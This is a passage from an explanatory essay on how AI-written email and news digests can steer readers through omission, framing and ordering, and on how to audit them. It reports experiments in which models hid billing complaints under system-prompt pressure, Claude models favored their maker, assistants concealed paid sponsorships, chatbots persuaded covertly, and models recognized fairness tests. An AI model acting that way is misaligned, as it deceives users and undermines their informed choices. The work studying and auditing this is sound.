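Framing concerns how a text presents what it includes. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, cite the political scientist Robert Entman, who defines framing as making some aspects of a situation more salient to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy.

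A digest for the owner of a café chain could involve gatekeeping, agenda-setting and framing. Leaving out a contract deadline is gatekeeping. It is agenda-setting if the digest opens with late deliveries every morning for a month and the owner comes to see them as the chain's biggest problem. It is framing if the digest describes a late delivery as "another failure by the supplier" when the supplier had blamed a closed road in its email.

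Scholars disagree about whether framing is separate from agenda-setting. Weaver and colleagues describe research that treats emphasis on particular attributes of an issue as a "second level" of agenda-setting, which brings it close to framing. Scheufele (2000) argues that the two rest on different premises. In this view, agenda-setting makes an issue come to mind more easily, while framing changes how people interpret it. The distinction is useful to someone checking a digest because they can spot a loaded phrase in the text, but a change in the reader's priorities doesn't appear in the digest or the inbox.

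### Experiments with altered newscasts

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They compared the voters' ranking of issues with the ranking in the news coverage those voters could see, and reported in 1972 that the two had a correlation of about 0.97. They suggested that readers judge an issue's importance by how much space a story about it gets and where the story appears.

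A correlation across a handful of issues in one town can't show whether coverage shapes voters' concerns, since editors may cover what voters already care about. In a later overview, McCombs reports that the vast majority of such comparisons give correlations of 0.50 or more, but these don't show the direction of influence either.

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) showed altered newscasts to residents of New Haven, Connecticut, at Yale University on several consecutive days. Participants believed they were watching recordings of the previous evening's news, but the researchers had cut some stories and inserted others from an archive. Participants rated the importance of national problems before the first broadcast and again a day after the last.

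In the first experiment, 13 people saw four extra stories, totaling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defense, while 15 others saw no defense stories. Defense rose from sixth to second among eight problems in the group that saw the stories and stayed where it was in the other. In the second experiment, groups of 14 or 15 each saw extra stories about one of three problems (defense, pollution or inflation) and none about the other two. Among people who saw stories about each problem, pollution rose from fifth to second and defense from sixth to fourth. Concern about inflation didn't increase, probably because it already averaged 18.5 on a scale with a maximum of 20.

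The stories also affected how people judged the president, an effect called priming. In the second experiment, viewers' ratings of Jimmy Carter on defense correlated with their ratings of his overall performance at 0.88 if they had seen the defense stories and 0.53 if they hadn't. By the same process, a café owner who reads about deliveries every morning might start judging a manager mainly on deliveries. The priming results were less consistent, however, and in the first experiment the relationship for judgments of Carter's competence was the opposite of what was expected.

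These groups were tiny, and the experiments show more about adding stories than about removing them. Four days of coverage raised a problem's standing, but in the second experiment defense and pollution kept their ranks among people whose newscasts had omitted them. The subjects a digest repeats may therefore change a reader's priorities faster than the ones it omits. Longer omissions may have more effect, since Iyengar and Kinder conclude in *News That Matters*, a book on their later work, that issues the news ignores lose credibility with viewers.

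Viewers who mentally argued with a story changed their priorities less, and people with more political knowledge argued more. Readers of a digest can argue only with the messages it includes. Iyengar and colleagues also told participants not to watch the national news at home that week, because anyone who compared the two versions might have discovered the changes. People who read only their digest likewise have no other version to compare it with.

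### A front page with one reader

Anyone can inspect a newspaper's front page, so rival editors can point out what it missed and researchers can compare it with other papers years later. McCombs and Shaw could do their study because voters in Chapel Hill had the same few newspapers and broadcasts available. A personal digest usually has one reader, and a researcher would need access to thousands of private inboxes to compare thousands of digests with their source messages. If a product played down messages about a competitor's service, each user would notice, at most, that they hadn't heard much about that service lately.

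In other ways, digest readers are better placed than newspaper readers. Readers of the newspaper in White's study couldn't see the wire copy its editor rejected, but people who get an email digest can open their inbox. They also know a lot about their own lives. Weaver and colleagues report that agenda-setting is strongest for issues that don't directly affect most people, such as foreign policy. A café owner whose rent is rising already knows that rent is a problem, even if the digest doesn't mention it. The news research therefore applies best to matters that a reader would learn about only from the messages, such as a dispute in another department.

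### Seeing the AI summary first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how an AI summary's position affects its influence. They asked 278 American adults to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

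The researchers took Amazon's own summaries and reversed the judgments by hand, for example changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", so that a product's positive and negative summaries covered the same features. The reviews were also either positive or negative, and each participant saw every combination of summary and reviews across the four products.

The following figures, calculated from the study's regression, show how far a summary moved people's opinion of a product in the summary's direction. They apply to someone whose previous rating was average.

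| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Both kinds of summary influenced people about twice as much when people saw them first. Negative summaries may have had a larger effect partly because the seller's descriptions had probably given people a good opinion of the products, which left more room for it to fall. Real reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, people's opinions moved further toward the reviews.

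A digest is in a stronger position to influence readers than the messages are, almost by design, because people read it first. The results also suggest that reading the original messages can correct the impression left by a misleading digest.

The experiment in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) also found that summaries at the top of a results page shifted attitudes on public issues more than summaries in the middle did. Position made no such difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

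Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the AI summary even though the summary had moved their rating further. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and helpfulness isn't the same as influence. Suppose a summary lowers someone's rating of a camera by two points, and four angry reviews then support that lower rating. The reviews may not change the rating any further, but the person could reasonably find them more helpful than the summary because they turned a suspicion into a firm belief. The results do show that asking readers which source they found useful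 is a poor way to measure what changed their opinions.

The experiment changed a summary's tone and position but never left out a topic, so it doesn't test omission. Its summaries were also more one-sided than real ones, and the purchases were hypothetical.

### Summaries that made one-sided threads look balanced

A summary can also mislead people about how many others hold a view. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated online discussions with two kinds of AI summary. One described the arguments in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

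The percentages made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarized threads look balanced, and people changed their opinions less after reading the summaries. CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives* (2026), a review of the study, notes that a language model wrote the threads and that all participants were in the United States. It also reports that neither kind of summary significantly changed people's willingness to join the discussion.

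The same could easily happen in a work digest. Suppose nine of ten colleagues object to a new supplier and one likes it. "The team discussed the supplier's price and its reliability" is accurate and mentions both sides, but the manager who reads it won't learn that almost the whole team objects. The sentence covers every argument but leaves out how many people made each one. A grader who checks only for missing arguments would give it full marks.

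The study also suggests that even a neutral summary can influence its reader. Adding the percentages would show the manager that opinion was nearly unanimous, but would also add pressure to agree. The manager should probably still have the numbers, because nine objections from people who have used the supplier are evidence about the supplier.

### The steering argument

The worry about digests can be put as a short argument:

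1. A digest has to select.
2. Selection shifts what the reader pays attention to.
3. The reader can't see what the digest rejected.
4. Therefore, a digest has unchecked influence over its reader.

A digest has to select, since eight lines can't convey everything in a hundred messages. But selection alone doesn't influence the reader. If the software picks the same eight messages the reader would have picked, it only saves the reader time.

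There is good evidence that selection can shift attention. In addition to the evidence from newscasts and product summaries, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports that people who saw AI summaries of online discussions wrote comments closer in meaning to the summaries and engaged less with the discussions. But any shift is relative to a baseline, and an ordinary inbox isn't neutral either. It usually puts the newest messages on top, which favors people who write later or send repeated reminders.

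shift toward a subject = its share of the reader's attention with the digest − its share without the digest

In the example digest, newsletters take up half the lines. Suppose they make up 40 of the 100 messages, and the reader normally spends 10% of reading time on them. If the reader now gives each line equal attention, the digest has raised newsletters' share of attention from 10% to 50%, a shift of 40 percentage points. Measured against the mix of messages in the inbox, the shift would be only 10 points. The reader's own habits are the better comparison, because hardly anyone gives every message equal time.

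The rejected items from an email digest are still in the inbox, so the claim that readers can't see them is false. But readers seldom look. The argument is weaker because a suspicious reader can check, though not much weaker, because readers need a reason to become suspicious. The claim is closer to the truth for a news digest, where the rejected articles may come from hundreds of sites the reader has never visited.

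The conclusion is also too strong. People other than the reader can catch a digest's omissions. A lawyer who gets no reply may phone, a colleague may mention the dispute at lunch, and the developer may test the software. Omissions also need to favor some subjects over others to count as influence. If a digest dropped one important message in five at random, the reader would miss a lot, but no subject would be favored on average.

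A weaker version of the argument still holds. If a digest's omissions follow a pattern, they can shift attention in a consistent direction, and readers will have difficulty noticing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because language models favor some content over other content even when they aren't instructed to. It can also happen when the digest is accurate. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions, although the summaries weren't meant to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the information was accurate.

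### Steering and manipulation

Most people would object more to manipulation than to mere influence, but definitions of manipulation differ on whether it requires intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation mainly by its process, as influencing people's decisions by deliberately getting around or weakening their capacity to reason. Manipulation in this sense always does "process harm", because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves. It may also do "outcome harm", by leading the person to a belief or action that is bad for them.

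Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which they read as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. The Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) say they follow Akbulut and colleagues but leave intent out. They define manipulation as influencing someone by "distorting, withholding, or structuring information" in ways that undermine informed decisions, and they treat it as a property of what a model produces. Their definition suits digests better because it explicitly includes withholding.

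Four cases show how much the choice matters:

| Case | By intent | By effect on informed decisions | By harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty search drops messages at random | No | Doubtful, since it pushes the reader in no particular direction | Only if a missed message does harm |
| An employer secretly tells the software to hide messages about pay | Yes | Yes | Only if employees are worse off |
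| A user asks not to see news about an election | No | No, unless the filter hides more than the user meant | Only if the user misses something they needed |
| A ranking learns to favor whatever gets clicks | Not at first | Yes, if it buries messages that matter | Only if the buried messages matter enough |

Random omissions are a fault, sometimes a serious one, but they are not really manipulation. Under a definition based only on outcomes, a broken search would count as manipulative when it misses a contract but not when it misses a coupon, although the software did the same thing both times.

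Employers may have good reasons to filter what a work digest includes. Few employees would mind if it left out automatic server alerts, and a hospital may have to keep patients' details out of it. Hiding messages about pay is different because it serves the employer at the employees' expense and works only if they don't know about it. In Inbox Triage, one of Zaman and colleagues' experiments, a similar hidden instruction pressures a model to suppress emails on a particular topic.

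A user who asks for no election news is steering their own attention, which they have every right to do. But a filter that works by topic will also hide the news that a polling station has moved, or that the election will close their children's school for a day. As with Cahyono's users who preferred short answers, the software can follow the words of a request and still defeat its purpose.

The click-trained ranking is the hardest case. It can bury letters about debt simply because the reader rarely opens them. Nobody at the company wants to hide those letters, so the omission isn't steering if steering requires intent. But the ranking consistently pushes the same kind of letter down, and the reader would probably object. Once the company learns this and keeps the ranking because clicks are good for business, the omission counts as steering even under the definition that requires intent.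 Similarly, Iyengar and colleagues attributed television editors' choices to routines, internal power struggles and commercial pressure, with little room for political motives, and still considered the political consequences enormous.

Under a workable test for digests, selection is manipulative if it follows a rule that the reader doesn't know about and would reject on reflection, and if the rule pushes the reader's attention in a consistent direction. This covers the employer's rule about pay and the ranking trained on clicks, but not the broken search or the user's own request. Usefully, the test can be applied without deciding whether a language model has intentions.

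Existing tests for manipulation don't measure what a digest leaves out. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India either discuss a topic in public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. They then counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The tactics included appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency, but not omission.

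When the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use such tactics, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds on policy, so the number of tactics is a poor measure of influence. Even the comparison group's cards presented a selection that favored one side. Because every condition included one-sided selection, the study can't show how much influence it had.

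### When suspicion of silence works

Economists have a reason to think people can protect themselves against withheld information. In 1981 Paul Milgrom analyzed a seller who knows a product's quality and can either prove it or say nothing. Suppose an honest inspector has graded the product from 1 to 10, with every grade equally likely. The seller can show the report or keep it private, but can't forge it.

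If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, they would value it at 5.5, so every seller with a grade of 6 or more would show the report. Silence would then mean a grade from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. That would lower the average for silence to 2, giving sellers with a 3 a reason to disclose, and then sellers with a 2. In the end, only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would know that silence meant a 1. Buyers' suspicion of silence would lead all the other sellers to disclose without any law requiring it.

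This depends on buyers knowing that a report exists. In 1985 Ronald Dye examined what happens when some sellers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Buyers can't tell these sellers from the ones who are hiding a bad report, so silence looks less damning and sellers can keep bad reports hidden.

The effect is easy to calculate if grades run evenly from 0 to 100. Let p be the chance that a seller has a report, and t the grade below which a seller hides it. At that cutoff, a seller gains nothing by speaking, so t must equal the value that buyers place on silence:

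t = [50(1 − p) + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t/100]

The top of the fraction combines sellers with no report, whose products average 50, with sellers who hide a grade below t, whose products average t/2.

| Chance that the seller has a report | Grades the seller hides |
|---|---|
| 100% | None above 0 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 10% | Below 49 |

If buyers are sure a seller has a report, the seller can't profit from hiding it. But when only one seller in ten has a report, a seller loses almost nothing by staying silent, and nearly half of those with reports hide them.

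For a digest, p is the reader's estimate of the chance that there was something to report. A café owner who expects the customer's signed contract on Tuesday will be suspicious if Tuesday's digest doesn't mention it, and will search the inbox. But if the digest omits a school's unexpected change of pickup point, the owner has no reason to look for it, and can't check for everything that might have happened overnight. Suspicion therefore protects readers best on subjects they already follow and worst on surprises, which are a large part of what they need a digest for.

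Another difference is that Milgrom's seller discloses information because buyers would otherwise pay less, whereas a digest with a faulty ranking doesn't improve when its reader becomes suspicious. The reader's only protection is to check what it left out. An employer who hides messages about pay does have something to lose, but only if employees suspect that such messages exist.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules say

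Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave, and both address true statements that mislead. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude models not to intentionally create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The models may choose what to emphasize out of compassion, as long as they don't mislead. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by emphasizing facts selectively or concealing relevant ones. By default, the assistant also shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth.

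| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| When is selective emphasis wrong? | When it intentionally creates a false impression | When it serves the assistant's own agenda |
| Must the model volunteer information? | Yes by default, if it is relevant, but other considerations can outweigh this | It shouldn't deliberately withhold what would materially change the user's understanding |
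| Can a business that builds on the model limit what it shares? | Yes, for legitimate business reasons, but the model should tell users what it can't help with | Yes, within limits, but not in order to manipulate users against their interests |

Both companies' rules against deception depend mostly on intent. A model that leaves out the contract deadline because it misjudged the message hasn't tried to deceive anyone, so it has broken neither rule. Anthropic's default of sharing relevant information comes closer to covering the mistake, but it doesn't specify how much a model may miss. Neither company's rules can help when a separate search tool fails to pass the message to the model.

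The employer's secret rule about pay is a clearer test. Under Anthropic's constitution, a digest that had to leave out a subject should at least tell employees that it can't cover some things, even if it can't explain why. Employees would then have a reason for suspicion, which Dye's buyers lack. The constitution also includes a warning sign that fits digests well, which is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing people in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Under the Model Spec, the agenda would be the employer's and not the assistant's, so the case depends on whether hiding the messages manipulates employees against their interests. It very likely does, but a model would have to infer that from an instruction that may describe the messages only as "off topic".

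## Testing whether omissions favour someone

A secret instruction to hide messages about pay may not make a digest's recall (the share of important items it includes) unusually low. Suppose 100 important messages arrive over a few weeks, and 20 of them are billing complaints. One digest misses 20 of the 100 at random, including four billing complaints. Another misses all 20 billing complaints and nothing else. Both have a recall of 80%, but anyone who reads only the second could think customers are happy with their bills.

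The two digests differ in differential omission, which compares how often a digest withholds important items on one subject, or from one sender, with how often it withholds other important items:

differential omission = (important target items withheld ÷ all important target items) − (other important items withheld ÷ all other important items)

With billing complaints as the target, the first digest scores 4/20 − 16/80, or 0. The second scores 20/20 − 0/80, or 1. A negative score means the digest favours the target.

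*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) introduces a related measure, Coverage Parity, which checks whether summaries cover documents from different social groups equally well. It counts every document, important or not, so a digest would fail for leaving out most of what salespeople send, even though it is meant to do that.

Counting only important items makes the score depend on who judges importance. If an employer labels complaints about pay as unimportant, those complaints drop out of the calculation and the digest looks fair. The people who label the messages should therefore finish before they learn which subject the test is about. They should also treat an item as withheld if it appears below the point where most readers stop reading. Otherwise a digest could list every billing complaint at the bottom and still score zero.

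### The Inbox Triage experiment

Zaman and colleagues measured differential omission, which they call the suppression rate, in their Inbox Triage experiment. An AI model sorted email for a fictional product manager, Alex Chen. Each inbox had 20 messages, and the model had to forward each one to Alex, flag it as urgent, draft a reply or archive it. Alex had asked to see anything from certain senders, including customers. The researchers counted a message as withheld if Alex should have seen it but the model archived it or drafted a reply instead.

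The model's system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the software, also named a topic that was attracting attention at the company. This was either billing complaints or a fictional competitor's product. The researchers varied three other things:

| What varied | Levels |
|---|---|
| Framing | Five, from a ban on letting the topic affect decisions to permission to hide messages about it |
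| Stated incentive | Three, from none to a performance measure that counts messages on the topic against the model |
| Messages on the topic | 2, 5 or 8 of the 20 |

Every combination was run twice for each topic and each of six models, for a total of 1,080 runs. In the table, a slope measures how much the suppression rate changed as the framing became more permissive or the incentive stronger.

| Model | Suppression rate with permission to hide | Framing slope | Incentive slope |
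|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | Between 0.25 and 0.72 | 0.166 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Between 0.25 and 0.72 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.153 | 0.028 |

Llama's rate was still 0.20 when it was told not to let the topic matter, while the other five models' rates stayed below 0.06. When the models had permission, the strongest incentive and eight messages on the topic, the rate reached 0.81 for Gemini and Llama and 0.94 for Grok.

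Stating an incentive strongly affected two models, Gemini and Grok, and barely affected the other four. Grok's incentive slope was larger than its framing slope. The researchers conclude that merely stating an incentive has no real effect on models, because the average incentive slope was 0.079, below the cutoff of 0.10 that they had set in advance. But that average combines all six models, so a line about performance measures may not be harmless in a digest that runs on Gemini or Grok.

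The researchers' sample transcript supports this reading. Gemini received the strongest incentive and no framing, so nothing in its instructions permitted it to hide messages. It archived all four important billing messages, including one from a customer threatening to cancel because a duplicate charge had gone unresolved for six weeks. It handled the other six important messages correctly. If Gemini had withheld four of the ten important messages at random, the chance of choosing exactly the four billing messages would be 1 in 210.

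Zaman and colleagues argue that each of these decisions is defensible on its own and that only the pattern reveals the suppression. That seems too generous to Gemini, because Alex had asked to see customers' messages. Anyone who opened the archive would recognize each decision as a mistake, but the pattern distinguishes a biased system from a careless one.

The researchers registered their predictions before running the experiment, and a hand check of 30 messages agreed completely with their labels for topic and correct action. But the experiment used only six handwritten inboxes and one wording for each condition. They tested other wordings only in two of their other experiments. No person read the results, so the experiment can't show what a real product manager would have noticed, and the models sorted messages without writing a digest. The researchers also didn't measure whether the models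 recognized the test. If they did, that might explain some of the good behavior.

Newer versions of at least some of the six models have since come out, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. It is also unclear which models the researchers tested, because their appendix lists "GPT-5.5" under the technical name for GPT-5 and "DeepSeek V4 Pro" under the name for DeepSeek V3.2. The rates are best treated as evidence that some models will suppress a topic when their instructions push them to, and that models differ greatly in this. They don't show how often any digest suppresses topics in practice.

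### Gmail and the campaign emails

With real mail, a difference in how two groups of senders are treated may have a cause other than favouritism. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022) examined how three email services treated campaign messages during the 2020 US election. Gmail marked a higher percentage of right-wing candidates' emails as spam, while Outlook and Yahoo marked a higher percentage of left-wing candidates' emails.

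In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned Google's parent company that, according to recent reports, Gmail was blocking Republicans' messages but not similar ones from Democrats. Krebs on Security (2025) traces the reports to a memo in which Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients, complained that Gmail suppressed links to the Republican fundraising site WinRed but not to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Google denies any political bias, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A federal judge and the Federal Election Commission had rejected earlier complaints of this kind, as Slashdot's *FTC Claims Gmail Filtering Republican Emails Threatens 'American Freedoms'* notes.

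The accusation depends on the two parties' messages being similar, but their campaigns may send different amounts of mail, to different lists, in different styles. The 2022 study found that the number of emails a side sent noticeably affected how much of its mail Gmail and Yahoo marked as spam. A gap between the parties' spam rates could therefore come from the senders' habits, the filter's treatment of each party, or both. A fairer test would send the same fundraising email to identical accounts, with a WinRed link in one copy and an ActBlue link in the other.

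### Changing only the sender or the topic

A test like that is a matched test. For a digest, a tester makes two copies of an inbox that differ only in the name of one sender, or in one detail of one message, and runs the digest on both many times. If the detail shouldn't matter, a fair digest satisfies:

chance of showing the message from sender A = chance of showing the same message from sender B

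Rickman used gender-swapped care records for a matched test of summaries, which required careful controls. Rickman removed records that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Software then confirmed that both versions of each record had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. Rickman also tested three programs for scoring emotional tone on the original records and dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same text. That program's bias could have been mistaken for bias in the summaries.

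Matched tests can also show whether a model favours the company that made it. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues had a user ask how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mention a possible investment in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased.

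In another of these tests, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labeled with different models' names. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. They also point out that a single answer can't reveal this kind of bias. It is just as hard to judge a single digest that leaves out one message about a competitor's product.

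A model's provider can introduce bias that the digest's developer did not choose. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 that repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" on subjects such as Hong Kong politics. A digest built on the same service might lose those items and report only a technical fault, or nothing. The case had no matched control, so it shows only what a tester should look for.

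A matched test can mislead if the model detects that it is a test. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The profiles differed only in names that suggested race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests.

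The design of the test affected the results about as much as the names did. When four candidates in one request had identical profiles, the models always ranked them equal, and 89% of the time they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers spread the names across profiles of different quality, the models mentioned a test only 2% of the time. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to the largest for any group of names.

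A digest tester should therefore put each version of a message in a separate, realistic inbox, shuffle the order, and add a known bias to some of the results to see whether the test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran reliably recovered large planted biases but not the smallest ones, so their results don't rule out small real biases. They were also nearly misled in one follow-up, where a large apparent effect of wording almost vanished once they noticed that the two groups of names had come with different applications.

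A name is only one signal of who someone is. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. A digest might treat two surnames alike but still favour a company address over a personal one, or fluent English over a second-language speaker's.

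### Why one reader can't detect steering

Suppose a digest omits 15% of important messages from one supplier and 5% of other important messages. A reader who wants to establish this needs enough messages to rule out bad luck. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two omission rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 15% and 5%, n is 7.84 × 0.175/0.01, or about 140. At two important messages a week from the supplier, collecting that many takes 70 weeks.

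| Omission rate for the target | Rate for other items | Important messages needed per group | Time at two a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 12 | 6 weeks |
| 25% | 5% | 46 | 23 weeks |
| 15% | 5% | 140 | 70 weeks |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | About 4 years |

A reader could detect crude suppression, as in the Gemini transcript, fairly quickly. Milder suppression is much harder to detect, even if the reader checks every message the digest left out, as these figures assume. A reader who relies on the digest and discovers only one miss in ten would, after 70 weeks, know of about two missed messages from the supplier and one from the others, which is too few to support a conclusion.

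Having more of the other messages doesn't help much. With ten times as many, the reader still needs about 104 messages from the supplier, which take a year to arrive. A reader who has no particular suspicion and checks 20 subjects should expect about one false alarm. To guard against that, the reader needs about 260 messages instead of 140, and the developer will probably have changed the model long before that many arrive.

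Matched tests are faster because they remove other differences between the messages. If changing the sender's name causes an omission in 10% of pairs and never prevents one, about 80 pairs give the same 80% chance of detecting the effect. A tester can run 80 pairs in an afternoon, but has to know which sender or subject to try.

### Who could pool the data

Seventy readers who each get two such messages a week could supply 140 in one week. The developer is best placed to combine them, since it already processes the mail and could test thousands of subjects, but it may also benefit from the bias. An employer might have access to staff accounts, but employees wouldn't trust it to investigate whether it had been hiding messages about pay.

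Outsiders would need volunteers, and a volunteer's inbox also contains messages from people who never agreed to take part. The messages could stay on each volunteer's device, where software would label the important ones as target items and report only four counts: target items shown, target items withheld, other items shown and other items withheld. Even these counts could reveal that somebody receives debt notices, so the organizers should see only totals across many people. Outsiders couldn't check the labels without reading the mail, so some volunteers would have to check a sample of their own.

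The totals should not be too broad, either. If one employer in 100 hid half of its staff's important messages about pay, and all the employers were the same size, the average differential omission would be only half a percentage point, and the developer's overall figures would look fine. A useful report would break the results down by employer, if each group was large enough to protect individuals.

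Auditors can avoid reading private mail by opening test accounts and filling them with invented messages. This tests the product people use, which is uncommon. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, reports that most earlier work on AI product recommendations used researchers' own queries and direct access to the models. Test accounts can reveal a rule that applies to everyone, but not an instruction that one employer added, and they may miss a bias that develops from months of a real person's clicks.

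### Assistants with sponsors

Companies that provide AI assistants increasingly have commercial reasons to favor some content. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google uses the content of its AI-generated answers to choose ads, and that Microsoft uses signals from conversations. None of this shows that anyone sells space in a digest, but experiments with shopping assistants show what might happen if they did.

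In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. Eighteen of the 23 recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The models did this more often for customers who seemed well off (64%) than for poorer ones (49%), so an auditor who tests with only one kind of user could misjudge the bias.

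In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a flight on an airline that was not a sponsor, and the models often suggested a sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, so every model would have passed a test that looked only for fabrications. But the models' answers concealed the price 21% of the time on average and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus never concealed the price and almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably, yet it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

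Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI. In an early attempt, the grading model was also given the assistant's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring". It classified only 3% of answers as concealing the sponsorship. When it graded only what the customer would read, the average for the open models was 72%. The same mistake would be easy to make with a digest, if a grader gave credit for a deadline that appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the final text.

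When customers asked for a neutral comparison table first, the open models' recommendations of sponsored flights fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. This works because customers know that other flights exist, whereas a digest reader can't ask for a comparison with a message they don't know exists.

An experiment suggests that neglecting the alternatives is an effective way to sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored.

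| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

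The score in the last column counts people who noticed no bias as zero. The warning and labels helped people identify the promoted books but didn't significantly reduce how often they chose them. The two tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues compare this to "selective neglect". They didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so this part of the study can't prove that neglect caused the choices.

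Putting sponsored books first had little effect by itself, but order may matter more in a digest. The chatbot displayed the other books beside the sponsored ones, and people had come to compare them. In an eight-line digest, moving one item up can push another out altogether.

Differential omission would catch a digest that hid messages about a sponsor's rival, but not one that added the sponsor's advertisements, because the formula counts only important items. A second measure covers unimportant ones:

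differential inclusion = share of the sponsor's unimportant items shown − share of other unimportant items shown

The two measures together can still miss bias that enters before the ranking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks only about the feature on which a sponsor's product is strongest. The customer answers truthfully, and a neutral recommender then picks the sponsor's product because it has no information about the customer's other preferences. A digest could introduce the same bias by asking new users which topics matter to them and leaving some topics off the list. A matched test should therefore start with the setup questions, because a test of the finished ranking would miss this bias.

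### Senders who write to get in

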